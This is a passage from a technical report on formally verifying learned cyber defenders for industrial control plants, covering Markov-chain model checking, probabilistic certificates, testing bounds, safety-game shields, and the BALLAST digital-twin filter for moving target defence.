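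In Le and Stadler's simulator, packet counts depend only on what the attacker is currently doing, and the size of their model implies 15 possibilities. The defender that reads one period of raw counts could therefore be described by 105 probabilities, one for each of its seven actions in each of the 15 situations. An engineer could estimate these by feeding simulated traffic to the policy, but the final result would be only as accurate as the estimates. The particle-filter defender is much harder to check because it carries 500 guesses from one decision to the next, and the Markov chain would have to include them.

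The sepsis study also removed the policy's inputs one at a time and recalculated the patient's probability of survival. The same test on a plant's defender would show whether it makes real use of a water-level reading.

A policy's share of correct decisions is a poor substitute for a calculated probability of failure. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) checks small networks whose weights were written by a language model. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states, yet its probability of meeting this requirement was zero. On an easier version without the fuel rule, networks that chose optimally in only 39% of states completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the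 outcome.

### Plants with continuous quantities

Water levels and temperatures vary continuously, so a program cannot list every state. Rounding the values, for example water levels to the nearest 10 mm, makes the list finite, but the computed probability of disruption may then be too high or too low. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) introduced a method that rounds soundly, meaning that the bounds it computes still hold for the original, unrounded system.

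The program MOSAIC covers the starting states with boxes. It uses branch and bound on the neural network to split each box into pieces in which the policy always chooses the same action. For each piece, it then uses interval arithmetic to compute a new box that contains every state the piece could lead to. The model also includes random faults. In the experiments, each action had a 20% chance of being carried out twice, much like an accidental double reset.

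The real state could lie anywhere in a box, so the program uses the piece with the highest probability of failure. The calculated probability is therefore never lower than the true one. If the bound is too high to be useful, MOSAIC splits the starting boxes further and recalculates.

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum and on a cart balancing a pole, using neural-network policies with three layers of 64 neurons. The analysis covered seven decisions ahead. It required about 225,000 abstract states and 50 minutes for the pendulum, and about 75,000 states and 30 minutes for the cart. The KTH defender makes a decision every 30 seconds, so seven decisions would cover three and a half minutes.

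*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extended the method to policies that keep choosing actions at random after training. It calculates a range for the probability of each action within a box of states. The results depended heavily on the shapes used to group states. For a bouncing ball over 20 decisions, boxes gave an upper bound of 63% on the probability of failure, while octagons proved that the same policy could not fail. For cruise control over seven decisions, the bound ranged from 62% after 29 minutes of computing to 3.1% after 152 minutes, again for the same policy. The higher bounds therefore mostly reflect the looseness of the method.

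Even the 3.1% would be of little use for a plant that runs all day, because a defender that decides once a minute completes more than 200 stretches of seven decisions a day, and adding up a 3.1% risk for each gives a total far above 100%. Marzari and colleagues list rare events over long horizons among the field's open problems.

### Certificates for probabilities

A probabilistic relative of the barrier certificate avoids the limit on time. It is a function $V$ that is never negative and tends to fall as the system runs. To prove that the system reaches a target with probability at least $\rho$ without passing through an unsafe state, $V$ must satisfy

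$$\begin{aligned}
&V(x) \le 1 && \text{in every starting state}\\
&V(x) \ge \tfrac{1}{1-\rho} && \text{in every unsafe state}\\
&\mathbb{E}[V(x')] \le V(x) - \varepsilon && \text{until the system reaches the target or } V \text{ reaches } \tfrac{1}{1-\rho}
\end{aligned}$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $\varepsilon$ is some positive number. For $\rho = 99.9\%$, $V$ would have to rise from 1 to 1,000 before the system could become unsafe. A quantity that falls on average does this with probability at most one in a thousand.

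Researchers train a neural network to act as $V$ and check the conditions on a grid of points. A limit on how steeply $V$ can change extends the result to all other states. This becomes difficult at high probabilities, since a guarantee of 99.9999% requires $V$ to climb from 1 to a million. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops et al., 2024) uses the logarithm of $V$ instead, which only has to climb from 0 to 13.8. The paper also calculates tighter limits on the steepness, and with both improvements it verifies neural policies at up to 99.9999%.

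The method needs the system's equations and the exact distribution of its random disturbances. It also needs a target, but a defender that runs for years has no natural target. Over a long enough time, any constant risk per minute, however small, adds up to near certainty. An engineer could instead verify recovery from a single incident, with the water level's return to 600–700 mm as the target.

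Training a policy might eventually produce a certificate with little extra work. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms learn a value function, which estimates the future reward from each state. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove that if a policy meets its requirement with probability 1, its value function yields a certificate of this, given suitable rewards and some technical conditions. They tested this on small grid worlds, where they could calculate the value function exactly, and confirmed the results with PRISM. A learned value function is approximate, so a verifier would still have to check it.

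### What failure-free tests can establish

All the probabilities above are calculated from a model. Figures from testing need no model of the plant but always leave some doubt. The 99th-percentile delay reported for BALLAST, the water-plant defence mentioned earlier, comes from testing.

Suppose a defender fails with an unknown probability $f$ in each test run, and the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-f)^n$. If this is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so an engineer can rule out that value of $f$ at 95% confidence. Setting $(1-f)^n$ equal to 0.05 gives the highest value that remains:

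$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After 50 runs without a failure, $f_{\max}$ is 5.8%. After 20 runs, the number Le and Stadler made against each attacker, it would be 13.9%. Proving compliance with the 99.9% daily requirement in this way would take 2,995 days without a failure, or more than eight years.

The 95% confidence level is a property of the test method. If the true failure probability were above 5.8%, fewer than 5% of such 50-run tests would finish without a failure. The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test, so 50 runs without a failure against one scripted attacker give no bound for a different attacker.

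### The rates that safety standards demand

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic safety systems. It sorts safety functions, such as closing a valve before a tank overflows, into four safety integrity levels. For functions that work continuously or that the plant needs more than once a year, each level sets a ceiling on dangerous failures per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and showing at 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$ takes $3.0/\lambda$ hours without a failure:

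| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour must stay below | Failure-free hours needed | In years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 342 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,420 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,200 |

Testing a hundred identical plants in parallel would take about four months to reach the first level, but 342 years to reach the fourth. A fast simulator could save time, but the result would then apply to the simulator rather than to a real plant.

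The table is a reasonable benchmark for a cyber defender that can cause an overflow, although the defender is not itself a safety function. The example defender's 53 dangerous pairs a year are about 600 times the first level's upper limit. The defender could also call on the plant's safety instrumented system up to 53 times a year. Engineers often design such a system on the assumption that the plant will need it no more than once a year, which is how IEC 61508 defines low demand.

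An engineer can measure how often the defender resets needlessly, then use the Markov chain to calculate the probability of disruption. If errors are independent, one needless reset in about 2,450 decisions is rare enough for the first level, and a few weeks of recordings could establish that rate. But if 30% of needless resets lead straight to another, the defender can make only one in 1.8 million decisions and still meet that level. The guarantee therefore depends far more on whether errors cluster than on the error rate, and clustering is harder to measure because consecutive needless resets are rare.

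### Attackers who adapt

A Markov chain model requires a fixed attacker, so its result holds only for that attacker. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021), which presents a learned defence for computer networks, acknowledges that assuming the attacker has a static strategy limits the practical use of its results.

An analysis can treat an attacker as fixed even if the attacker learned during training. Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, trained an agent to cross a 6 × 6 grid while an adversary learned to collide with it. They then built a Markov chain for PRISM from 100 further episodes. The chain's states included only the agent's positions, not the adversary's, so the results cannot cover an adversary that later changes its behaviour.

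The attacker's strategy can greatly affect the probability of a double reset. Suppose an intruder can send one burst of traffic a day, and the burst makes the example defender reset the PLC with probability 0.5 at its next decision. A burst sent at a random moment contributes to a double reset only if a needless reset comes just before or after it, which has a probability of about 1%. If the intruder instead waits for a needless reset, which takes 100 minutes on average, and then sends the burst, the burst causes a double reset half the time.

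To cover both intruders, an engineer can leave the attacker's choices open. The model is then a Markov decision process again, but this time the choices belong to the attacker, because the policy has already fixed the defender's. The program calculates the highest probability of failure that any strategy can achieve:

$$v_k(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \pi(s), a)\, v_{k-1}(s')$$

where $a$ ranges over the attacker's possible moves. PRISM and Storm can both calculate this, and nobody has to think of the patient strategy in advance. The result holds for every attacker who is limited to the moves in the model, including one who studies the defender and adapts.

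This bound is often pessimistic because the calculation assumes the attacker knows the full state, including the water level and the condition of every machine, and a real intruder usually knows less. The model is also larger than a Markov chain because it has to keep the outcomes of every attacker move. The engineer has to limit the attacker's time or number of attempts, because an intruder who can try again every minute will eventually succeed with a probability close to 1, whatever the defender's error rate. If even a small probability of disruption is unacceptable, the engineer has to ask whether the defender has a strategy that no attacker can beat, which is the subject of safety games.

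## Safety games and filters on the defender's actions

In a safety game, a defender tries to keep a system out of its unsafe states forever, and an attacker tries to force it into one. Solving the game shows whether the defender has a strategy that no attacker in the model can beat. The solution also lists, for every state, the actions that keep such a strategy available. An engineer can use this list as a filter, known as a shield, between the neural-network policy and the plant, and let the policy choose among the permitted actions.

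The proof is then about the filter instead of the neural network. The network can be any size, and retraining it does not affect the proof, because the filter blocks forbidden actions before they reach the plant. The earlier rule that a reset may start only between 560 and 740 mm works the same way, but a person had to derive it. A program that solves a safety game derives such rules automatically.

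### Where shielding comes from

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning. One of its examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

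The resulting game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow could add 6 litres. This limit follows from the flow rates and the three-second rule, and was not itself written into the specification.

A shield can be placed before the policy, where it gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. It can also be placed after the policy, where it lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones, and this works even if the policy has finished training. The KTH policy already scores all seven of its actions, so a shield could choose the permitted action with the highest score.

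The learning programs found the best way to run the valve sooner with a shield than without one. But a policy trained with a shield may still propose unsafe actions, because training never exposes it to their consequences. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields prevent every violation and block an action only if it could lead to one. Both proofs depend on the model of the environment. If the plant does something the model rules out, the game is defined as won, so the shield permits every action from then on.

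### How to solve the game

The algorithm works backwards from failure:

1. List every position in the game. A position consists of the state of the system, whose turn it is, and anything the specification needs to remember, such as the time since the last reset.
2. Mark every unsafe position as lost.
3. Mark an attacker's position as lost if at least one of the attacker's moves leads to a lost position. Mark a defender's position as lost if all of the defender's moves do.
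4. Repeat the third step until it adds nothing new.

The remaining positions form the winning region. The shield permits a move if the game stays in that region whatever the attacker does next.

The time needed to solve a safety game grows in proportion to the number of positions and moves. Exactly one player has a winning strategy from each position. If the attacker has one from the starting position, training cannot produce a defender that guarantees safety against that attacker.

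### A game small enough to solve by hand

Suppose the water in a tank is inside the safe envelope when it is 0, 1 or 2 steps from its normal level, and outside it at 3 steps. In each round, the defender either waits or resets the PLC. If the defender waits while the PLC is compromised, the attacker can move the water one step further from normal. If the defender waits while the PLC is clean, the PLC moves the water one step back towards normal. A reset cleans the PLC, but the water moves one step further from normal while the PLC restarts.

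An attacker who can retake the PLC as soon as a reset ends always wins. From step 0 with a compromised PLC, waiting and resetting both lead to step 1 with a compromised PLC. Two rounds later the water is outside the envelope. Starting with a clean PLC delays this by only a round or two. A wider envelope would also only delay it, since an attacker facing ten steps would need ten rounds.

Now suppose the attacker can retake the PLC only after it has run cleanly for a full round:

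| Steps from normal | PLC | After waiting | After a reset | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clean | 0, clean or compromised | 1, clean | Both |
| 1 | Clean | 0, clean or compromised | 2, clean | Both |
| 2 | Clean | 1, clean or compromised | 3, unsafe | Wait |
| 0 | Compromised | 1, compromised | 1, clean | Both |
| 1 | Compromised | 2, compromised | 2, clean | Reset |
| 2 | Compromised | 3, unsafe | 3, unsafe | None |

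The algorithm first marks step 2 with a compromised PLC as lost, because both actions lead outside the envelope. It marks no other position, because at step 1 with a compromised PLC, waiting leads to the lost position but a reset does not. The defender can therefore hold this attacker off forever from steps 0 and 1, and from step 2 if the PLC is clean.

The shield has to look ahead to achieve this. Waiting at step 1 with a compromised PLC would leave the water at step 2, which is still inside the envelope, but nothing the defender did afterwards could keep it there.

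The shield keeps the tank safe, but it does not prevent unnecessary resets. It permits resets of a clean PLC at steps 0 and 1. Even with no attacker present, a policy that reset whenever it could would soon be restarting the PLC every other round and holding the water near its limit, which would make the plant hardly usable.

### Five networks that a defender can hold

*Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) measured this gap between safety and usefulness on a small computer network with an internet-facing gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. Each machine is clean, compromised, detected (compromised, and the defender knows it), isolated or destroyed. The defender and attacker take turns. The defender can monitor, isolate, restore or repair one machine per turn, while the attacker can spread to a connected machine or destroy one it controls.

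The defender must prevent the database and the backup server from being compromised or destroyed at the same time, and keep at least three machines active. The attacker may use its "destroy" action at most twice.

The algorithm treats a position that breaks the defender's limits as unsafe, but it enforces the attacker's limit by removing moves from the game. If breaking the attacker's limit also made a position unsafe, the attacker could win by breaking it. Keeping the limits separate also lets an engineer change the assumed threat without changing the safety requirement. Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that restricting the attacker never shrinks the defender's winning region.

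The game has 150,000 positions, of which 100,000 are unsafe from the outset. The algorithm marks another 26,270 as lost, which leaves 23,730 in the winning region. These include the starting position, where the attacker holds only the gateway.

Hsain and Almuhammadi then made four variants of the network or its limits. In all five configurations, the defender has a winning strategy from the start. To see how well the defence works in practice, they trained an attacker and a defender against each other, with the shield keeping play inside the winning region. They measured the average share of clean machines over the last 200 of 3,000 training episodes, in ten separate runs:

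| Configuration | Winning positions | Clean machines |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 23,730 | 53.9% |
| 13 links between machines instead of 6 | 23,310 | 22.7% |
| No limit on "destroy" actions | 20,526 | 47.5% |
| Only two machines have to stay active | 33,966 | 77.9% |
| Direct link from gateway to workstation removed | 23,858 | 80.7% |

Although the winning regions of the 13-link network and the network without the direct link differ by only 548 positions, the defender kept 22.7% of machines clean in the first and 80.7% in the second. Extra links do not change which machines the attacker can eventually reach, but they let it spread faster, so the defender spends more of its time catching up.

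Neither network broke the safety requirement during these runs. The requirement allows most machines to be compromised or cut off, as long as the database and backup server do not fall at the same time and three machines stay active. It counts a compromised machine as active. A shield enforces only what the specification contains, so anything else the owner wants has to come from the policy's training or the network's design.

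The size of the winning region is also a poor guide to which change to make. Requiring two active machines instead of three enlarges the region by 43%, while removing the direct link enlarges it by only 0.5%. But removing the link left more machines clean without weakening the requirement. The percentages are less certain than the proofs, because a better attacker might do more damage than the one used in training.

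The study has two important gaps when applied to an industrial plant. Its model includes no physical process, so isolating a machine cannot disturb anything outside the network. It also assumes that both players see the full state, so the shield can permit different actions for a clean machine and for one the attacker has secretly compromised. A real defender could not tell which actions were permitted.

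### Checking one action at a time

An earlier design for cyber defence filters actions without solving a game. In *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee (2021) combined a learned policy with an SMT constraint solver. They tested it on simulated industrial systems with 100 and 200 devices. The defender decides how many anomaly detectors to switch on and how suspicious a device must look before the defender restarts it and reinstalls its software.

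The solver checks some constraints before the defender acts. It looks for a way to carry out the proposed action that keeps the detectors' expected energy use within a limit and leaves enough detectors running on each device. If no such way exists, the policy receives a penalty and has to propose another action. In every test, this check increased the average reward.

The defender checks the constraints on actual energy use and on the loss from reinstalling software on healthy devices only after acting, because they depend on what happens. A violation leads to a penalty, which may improve later decisions but does not undo the loss. Reinstalling software on a healthy device is much like resetting a healthy PLC, so this design does not prevent the kind of harm that matters most in a plant.

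The defender can also learn new constraints. If cutting a particular connection repeatedly causes an unacceptable loss, the defender stops cutting it. The loss has to occur several times first, so this kind of learning belongs in a simulator.

Checking one action at a time also leaves out later consequences that a safety game takes into account. In the tank game, a one-step check of the water level would permit waiting at step 1 with a compromised PLC, because step 2 is inside the envelope.

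Dutta and colleagues report that in 99% of simulated attacks, their defender removed the attacker from every device before the attacker had compromised half of them. This success rate does not measure the share of decisions that met the constraints, and the researchers do not report how often the defender broke the constraints that it checks only afterwards.

### Shields that allow a small risk

Alshiekh and colleagues' shields block any action that has even a tiny chance of leading to a lost position. If one restart in a million takes too long, such a shield might block every reset. Later designs therefore allow some risk. A common one, the δ-shield, compares each action with the safest one available and blocks it if the extra risk is too large.

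*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that δ-shields do not limit the total risk, because small risks add up over many decisions. In one test, a device had to serve requests without running out of battery. The probability of failure was supposed to be at most 1%, but with one version of the δ-shield it was 47.9%, the same as with no shield.

They also prove that no shield can always keep the risk within a limit without interfering with some safe policies. Suppose an incident affects one of two tanks, each with probability 50%, and the defender can respond with a safe action or one that always causes an overflow. The limit on the probability of an overflow is 50%. A policy that takes the dangerous action for only one of the tanks meets the limit, but a policy that takes it for both does not. When an incident affects the first tank, the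 shield has no information about what the policy would have done for the second, so it has to block some safe policies or allow some unsafe ones.

Heck and colleagues instead build a shield step by step. It starts by permitting only the safest actions. A program then goes through recorded decisions and permits each one if the total risk of everything permitted so far stays within the limit. They tested this on a simulated delivery drone that had a 24% chance of failure without a shield, with a limit of 20%:

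| Shield | Probability of failure | Actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| No risk allowed | 0% | 21% |
| δ-shield | 24% | 100% |
| Built from recorded decisions | 20% | 66% |
| Built while the drone operates | 16% | 54% |

All these shields are fast enough for a plant. Even on a model with 87,000 states, the slowest handled about 900 decisions per second.

These filters are harder to use on a plant that runs for years. The limit applies to an entire run, so a defender could use up its allowance early and be left with only the safest actions. The version built during operation can update only between runs, because Heck and colleagues show that updating during a run can break the guarantee. An engineer would have to divide the plant's operation into separate periods, such as days or incidents, and set a limit for each.

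### Learning the probabilities from data

To build any of the shields in that study, the engineer must know the exact probability of every outcome. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They estimate a range for each probability from samples, and the shield must work for every value in that range.

The shield keeps a violation budget $y$, the probability of failure that it may still allow. For each action $d$ in state $s$, it assigns a budget $v(s')$ to every possible next state, which cannot be lower than the smallest risk achievable from there. It permits the action if

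$$\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,d)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, v(s') \le y$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,d)$ contains all the probabilities that fit the data.

For example, suppose the budget is a 1% risk of failure, and a reset that takes too long would leave the plant with at least a 30% risk. If the data show that resets take too long at most 2% of the time, this uses 0.6 percentage points of the budget, and the shield can permit the reset as long as the risk in all other cases is low enough. If the data show only that resets take too long at most 4% of the time, the worst case uses 1.2 percentage points, so the shield blocks the reset.

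In the experiments, the estimated ranges were built to contain all the true probabilities with 95% confidence. If they do, every policy that obeys the shield is guaranteed to keep the probability of failure below the limit. With few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Shields based on single best estimates were always available, but when data were scarce they often let the probability of failure exceed the limit.

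Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used up to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action in small games such as Pacman. The same number for each of the KTH model's 52,500 combinations would come to about a billion samples. Collecting them on one emulated network, at 30 seconds each, would take about a thousand years, so they would have to come from a faster simulator. The ranges also reflect only how attackers behaved while the engineers collected the data.

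A shield can instead treat the attacker as a player who always makes the move that is worst for the defender. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that does this for simple grid games. The software automatically writes the model for the PRISM model checker and computes the shield once, before training. An engineer would have to supply the equivalent model of a plant and its network.

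### When the defender cannot see the state

All of these shields require the defender to know the current state. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) instead tracks every state the system could be in, updating this set after each action and observation. It permits an action only if the action is safe in all of these states and the defender can still avoid danger afterwards.

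This method needs a list of every event that can happen, but not how likely each event is. If the list is complete, the system never enters an unsafe state during or after training. Extra events make the shield more cautious without breaking this guarantee, but a missing event can break it. In the experiments, policies without a shield sometimes still made unsafe choices after training, but shielded ones did not.

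In the tank game, this caution can make the defender reset the PLC every other round forever, even if the attacker has left. Suppose the defender sees the water level but not whether the PLC is compromised. When a reset ends at step 2, the PLC is certainly clean, so the defender waits and the water returns to step 1. By then, the attacker may have retaken the PLC. Waiting again would be safe if the PLC is still clean but would lose the game if it is not, so the shield permits only a reset. The reset takes the water back to step 2, and the cycle repeats.

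The KTH defender's packet counts would rarely rule out any state, so the shield would rely on its record of past resets. In the tank game, a defender in this position can still keep the water safe from step 0, but it soon has to reset the PLC every second round. The shield would therefore work much like the timers described earlier and leave the trained policy little to decide.

Tracking every possible state also takes a lot of computation in large models. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide a model into parts and compute a shield for each. This let them handle environments about a hundred times larger than comparable methods could.

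Using probabilities can make a shield less cautious. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, start with a shield designed for a defender that sees everything. They then estimate from data how often the sensors misread each state, and calculate a set $\mathcal{B}$ of beliefs that fit the observations so far. Their shield permits action $d$ if

$$\min_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_s b(s)\, \chi(s, d) \ge \beta$$

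where $\chi(s, d)$ is 1 if the original shield permits $d$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. With $\beta$ at 99%, the defender in the tank game could wait at step 1 whenever every belief in the set gives at least a 99% chance that the PLC is clean.

The guarantee is weaker in return, because it covers a limited number of steps, allows a small probability of failure, and holds only with the confidence that the sensor data support. The full method was also too slow for the largest models in the tests. A faster version samples beliefs instead of enclosing all of them, so it has no such guarantee. The KTH defender's particle filter has the same weakness, because its 500 guesses may miss the state that matters.

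Scarbro and Mangal also assume that the engineer knows exactly how the system changes from one state to the next. In a plant under attack, this includes the probability that the attacker retakes the PLC in each round. If the engineer's estimate of that probability is too low, the shield may permit the defender to wait while the attacker is moving the water.

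## Checking each action against a model of the physical process

A shield computed from a safety game works on a finite list of states, but water levels and temperatures vary continuously. Engineers can build a filter that handles continuous quantities directly by using the plant's equations to prove that a control rule is safe. Where they lack usable equations, they can train a neural network, known as a digital twin, to forecast how each action will affect the plant.

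### Rules proved from the plant's equations

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, explain the first approach with a water tank. The level $x$ must stay between 0 and a maximum $m$. A controller sets the rate $f$ at which the level changes, and it acts again after at most $\varepsilon$ seconds. The tank cannot overflow in the meantime if

$$f \le \frac{m - x}{\varepsilon}$$

For example, if the maximum water level is 800 mm, the current level is 785 mm and the controller acts every 30 seconds, it may let the water rise by at most 0.5 mm per second.

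An engineer can prove this rule safe in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that VerSAILLE also uses. The claim has the form

$$\mathit{Init} \rightarrow [(\mathit{Ctrl};\, \mathit{Plant})^*]\, \mathit{Safe}$$

$\mathit{Ctrl}$ contains every choice the rule permits, and $\mathit{Plant}$ contains the differential equations. The formula means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies $\mathit{Init}$, it stays safe however many times the controller acts and the plant responds. The proof uses an invariant, so it covers any length of time and doesn't require rounding the water level.

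Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method turns the proved model into tests that a computer can run in the plant, and produces a proof that the tests are correct. One test, the controller monitor, checks whether the model permits a proposed action. Another, the model monitor, checks whether the plant then responded as the equations predict.

In this report's example tank, the controller monitor would allow a reset only when the level is between 560 and 740 mm. The model monitor would check that the level never changes by more than 1 mm per second. If a reset starts at 700 mm and the level is 775 mm a minute later, the water has risen faster than the model allows, possibly because of a faulty valve or an attacker. The 740 mm limit then no longer protects the tank, because it assumes the level rises by at most 1 mm per second.

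Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, place both monitors around a learning program. While the model monitor detects no mismatch, the program may choose only actions that the controller monitor permits. They prove that the system then stays safe throughout training if the model is accurate. With a safe fallback, the proof also covers the finished policy.

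They tested this on a simulated car that follows another. After 100,000 training steps, they ran each policy from 12,848 starting states:

| Outcome | With monitors | Without monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
| Lost the car ahead | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Followed properly | 473 | 72 |

The monitors prevented every crash, but the car still completed its task from less than 4% of the starting states. As with the game-based shields, the proof covers only safety, and how well the policy does its task depends on training.

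When the model monitor finds a mismatch, Fulton and Platzer let their program take any action, reasoning that a rule derived from a wrong model may itself be dangerous. This makes sense for a car that has slipped on ice, but in a plant an attack is a likely cause of a mismatch, and that would be a bad time to lift every restriction on the defender. Mitsch and Platzer switch to a fallback action instead.

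Another option is to correct the model. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes changing the equations, the control rule and the proof together, so that the new rule is also proved safe. In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), Fulton, Hunt and colleagues also favour this approach, although their experiments were exploratory and used a video game.

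### Limits that adapt to measurements

A model that covers the worst case can make a filter too cautious. Let $D$ be an upper bound on the tank's drift, in millimetres per second. A 60-second reset is safe if it starts at a level $h$ with

$$500 + 60D \le h \le 800 - 60D$$

With $D = 1$, the range is the familiar 560 to 740 mm. If measurements showed that the drift never exceeds 0.5 mm per second, the range would widen to 530 to 770 mm. An engineer can prove the rule for all values of $D$ at once and let the software update $D$ while the plant runs.

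Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, developed a language for writing such filters. One of their examples is a train that has to stop before a certain point, although exactly how strongly its brakes respond is unknown. Repeated measurements of the acceleration narrow the range of possible brake responses, so the filter can let the train accelerate in more situations. The engineer has to prove that each way of updating the range is valid. Because the measurements contain random noise, the range may occasionally be wrong, so the guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

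Unlike the train's brakes, an attacker may change behaviour over time. Someone who controls a pump could keep the water calm for a week, until the filter lowers $D$ to 0.5, and then raise the level by 1 mm per second during a reset that starts at 770 mm. The water would reach 830 mm. For a plant under attack, $D$ must therefore be based on what the pumps and valves can physically do, and measurements of past drift cannot safely lower it.

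### BALLAST: a forecast before every change of address

BALLAST, the water-plant defence mentioned earlier, uses a learned digital twin. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues designed BALLAST to protect a network by moving target defence, which means changing the machines' addresses every few minutes so that an intruder's map of the network goes out of date.

These changes can disturb the process because packets in transit during a change may get lost. If a lost packet carries a command to move a valve, the valve stays in the wrong position until the controller's next cycle, half a second later.

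The researchers modelled their plant on the Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) testbed, a small water treatment plant built for security research. They took the safe envelope from its alarm limits: 500–800 mm for one tank, 800–1,000 mm for another, and 6.75–7.25 for the water's pH. A policy trained with Proximal Policy Optimization chooses how to shuffle the addresses and how long to wait before the next change, between two and ten minutes.

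Each proposed change then goes through these steps:

1. The software estimates how much the change will delay control messages.
2. The twin, a neural network trained on five days of SWaT recordings, takes the last 50 seconds of data and forecasts the next 10 seconds.
3. The filter widens the forecast by two margins. One is the 99th percentile of the twin's past errors. The other is a guard band of 20% of the distance from the middle of the envelope to its edge.
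4. The filter permits the change if the widened forecast stays inside the envelope, the pumps and valves could physically produce the forecast, and installing the change should take no more than 50 milliseconds.
5. Otherwise, the addresses stay as they are until the next decision.

For the first tank, the error margin is about 11 mm and the guard band is 30 mm. The forecast level therefore has to lie between about 541 and 759 mm.

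When the filter permits a change, the old addresses keep working for another 16 milliseconds so that messages already in transit can arrive. The policy receives a penalty for each blocked proposal, meant to teach it to avoid unsafe ones. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues tried similar penalties in their video game and found that they lowered overall performance without steering the program away from danger. In BALLAST, the filter still blocks about 10% of proposals after training.

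A separate check uses the fact that water does not appear or vanish. If $V$ is the volume in a tank, the residual is

$$r = \left|\frac{dV}{dt} - \text{inflow} + \text{outflow}\right|$$

The inlet valve normally lets in 2.5 cubic metres per hour and the pump removes 1.8, so the volume should grow by 0.7 cubic metres per hour. If the level sensor shows no growth, the residual (the difference between expected and measured growth) is 0.7, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.35. If the twin still agrees with the sensor, someone has probably manipulated the data and the twin has learned from it. If the twin and the sensor suddenly disagree while the measured growth matches the flows, the twin is probably wrong. In both cases, the addresses stay unchanged and an operator receives an alert.

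### What the BALLAST tests showed

Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues simulated the physical process and emulated the network, so no real water, PLC or industrial switch took part. They wrote the simulator from the plant's documented equipment data and kept it separate from the twin. Each defence went through 50 runs of 30 minutes:

| Defence | Unpredictability of addresses (bits) | Violations in 50 runs | Tracking error | Packets lost |
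|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0% |
| Changes at random times | 4.2 | 18 | 1.850 | 15.3% |
| Changes after an anomaly alarm | 2.1 | 1 | 0.120 | 1.5% |
| RL-MTD | 3.9 | 5 | 0.920 | 5.9% |
| BALLAST without its filter | 4.1 | 8 | 1.250 | 7.2% |
| BALLAST | 3.5 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.08% |

A violation means a level or the pH was outside its limits for two readings in a row, taken one second apart. The tracking error measures how far the process strayed from its target. RL-MTD, the closest published alternative, also uses reinforcement learning to time the address changes but has no digital twin. Changing addresses at random times disturbed the process far more than having no defence.

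The comparison with BALLAST's own unfiltered version is the most informative because it shows that the safety comes from the filter rather than the trained policy. The comparison with RL-MTD is less certain. The difference of five violations to none has a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and 50 runs without a violation are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8%.

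The researchers simulated an intruder who sent 3,600 probes in half an hour. Without a defence, 99.5% of the probes reached a live machine, compared with 14.8% under BALLAST. RL-MTD did slightly better, at 12.4%, because no filter blocked any of its changes. BALLAST increased the time an intruder needed to find all the machines from 12 seconds to about five minutes. It does not stop an intruder who already controls a workstation that communicates with the PLCs, which is the route the attacker takes in the KTH study.

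The researchers also tested an attacker who corrupts 10% of the records used to retrain the twin. The checks on the twin reduced the share of trials in which the poisoned version approved an unsafe action from 78.5% to 12.1%. That is still about one trial in eight, so an attacker could still succeed by trying repeatedly.

BALLAST may cause more problems on real equipment because it briefly keeps old and new addresses active at the same time. The researchers cite measurements in which two of six commercial switches slowed to 12 and 30 updates per second under similar conditions. They expect first results from tests with real PLCs in early 2027.

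### Why the forecast is not a proof

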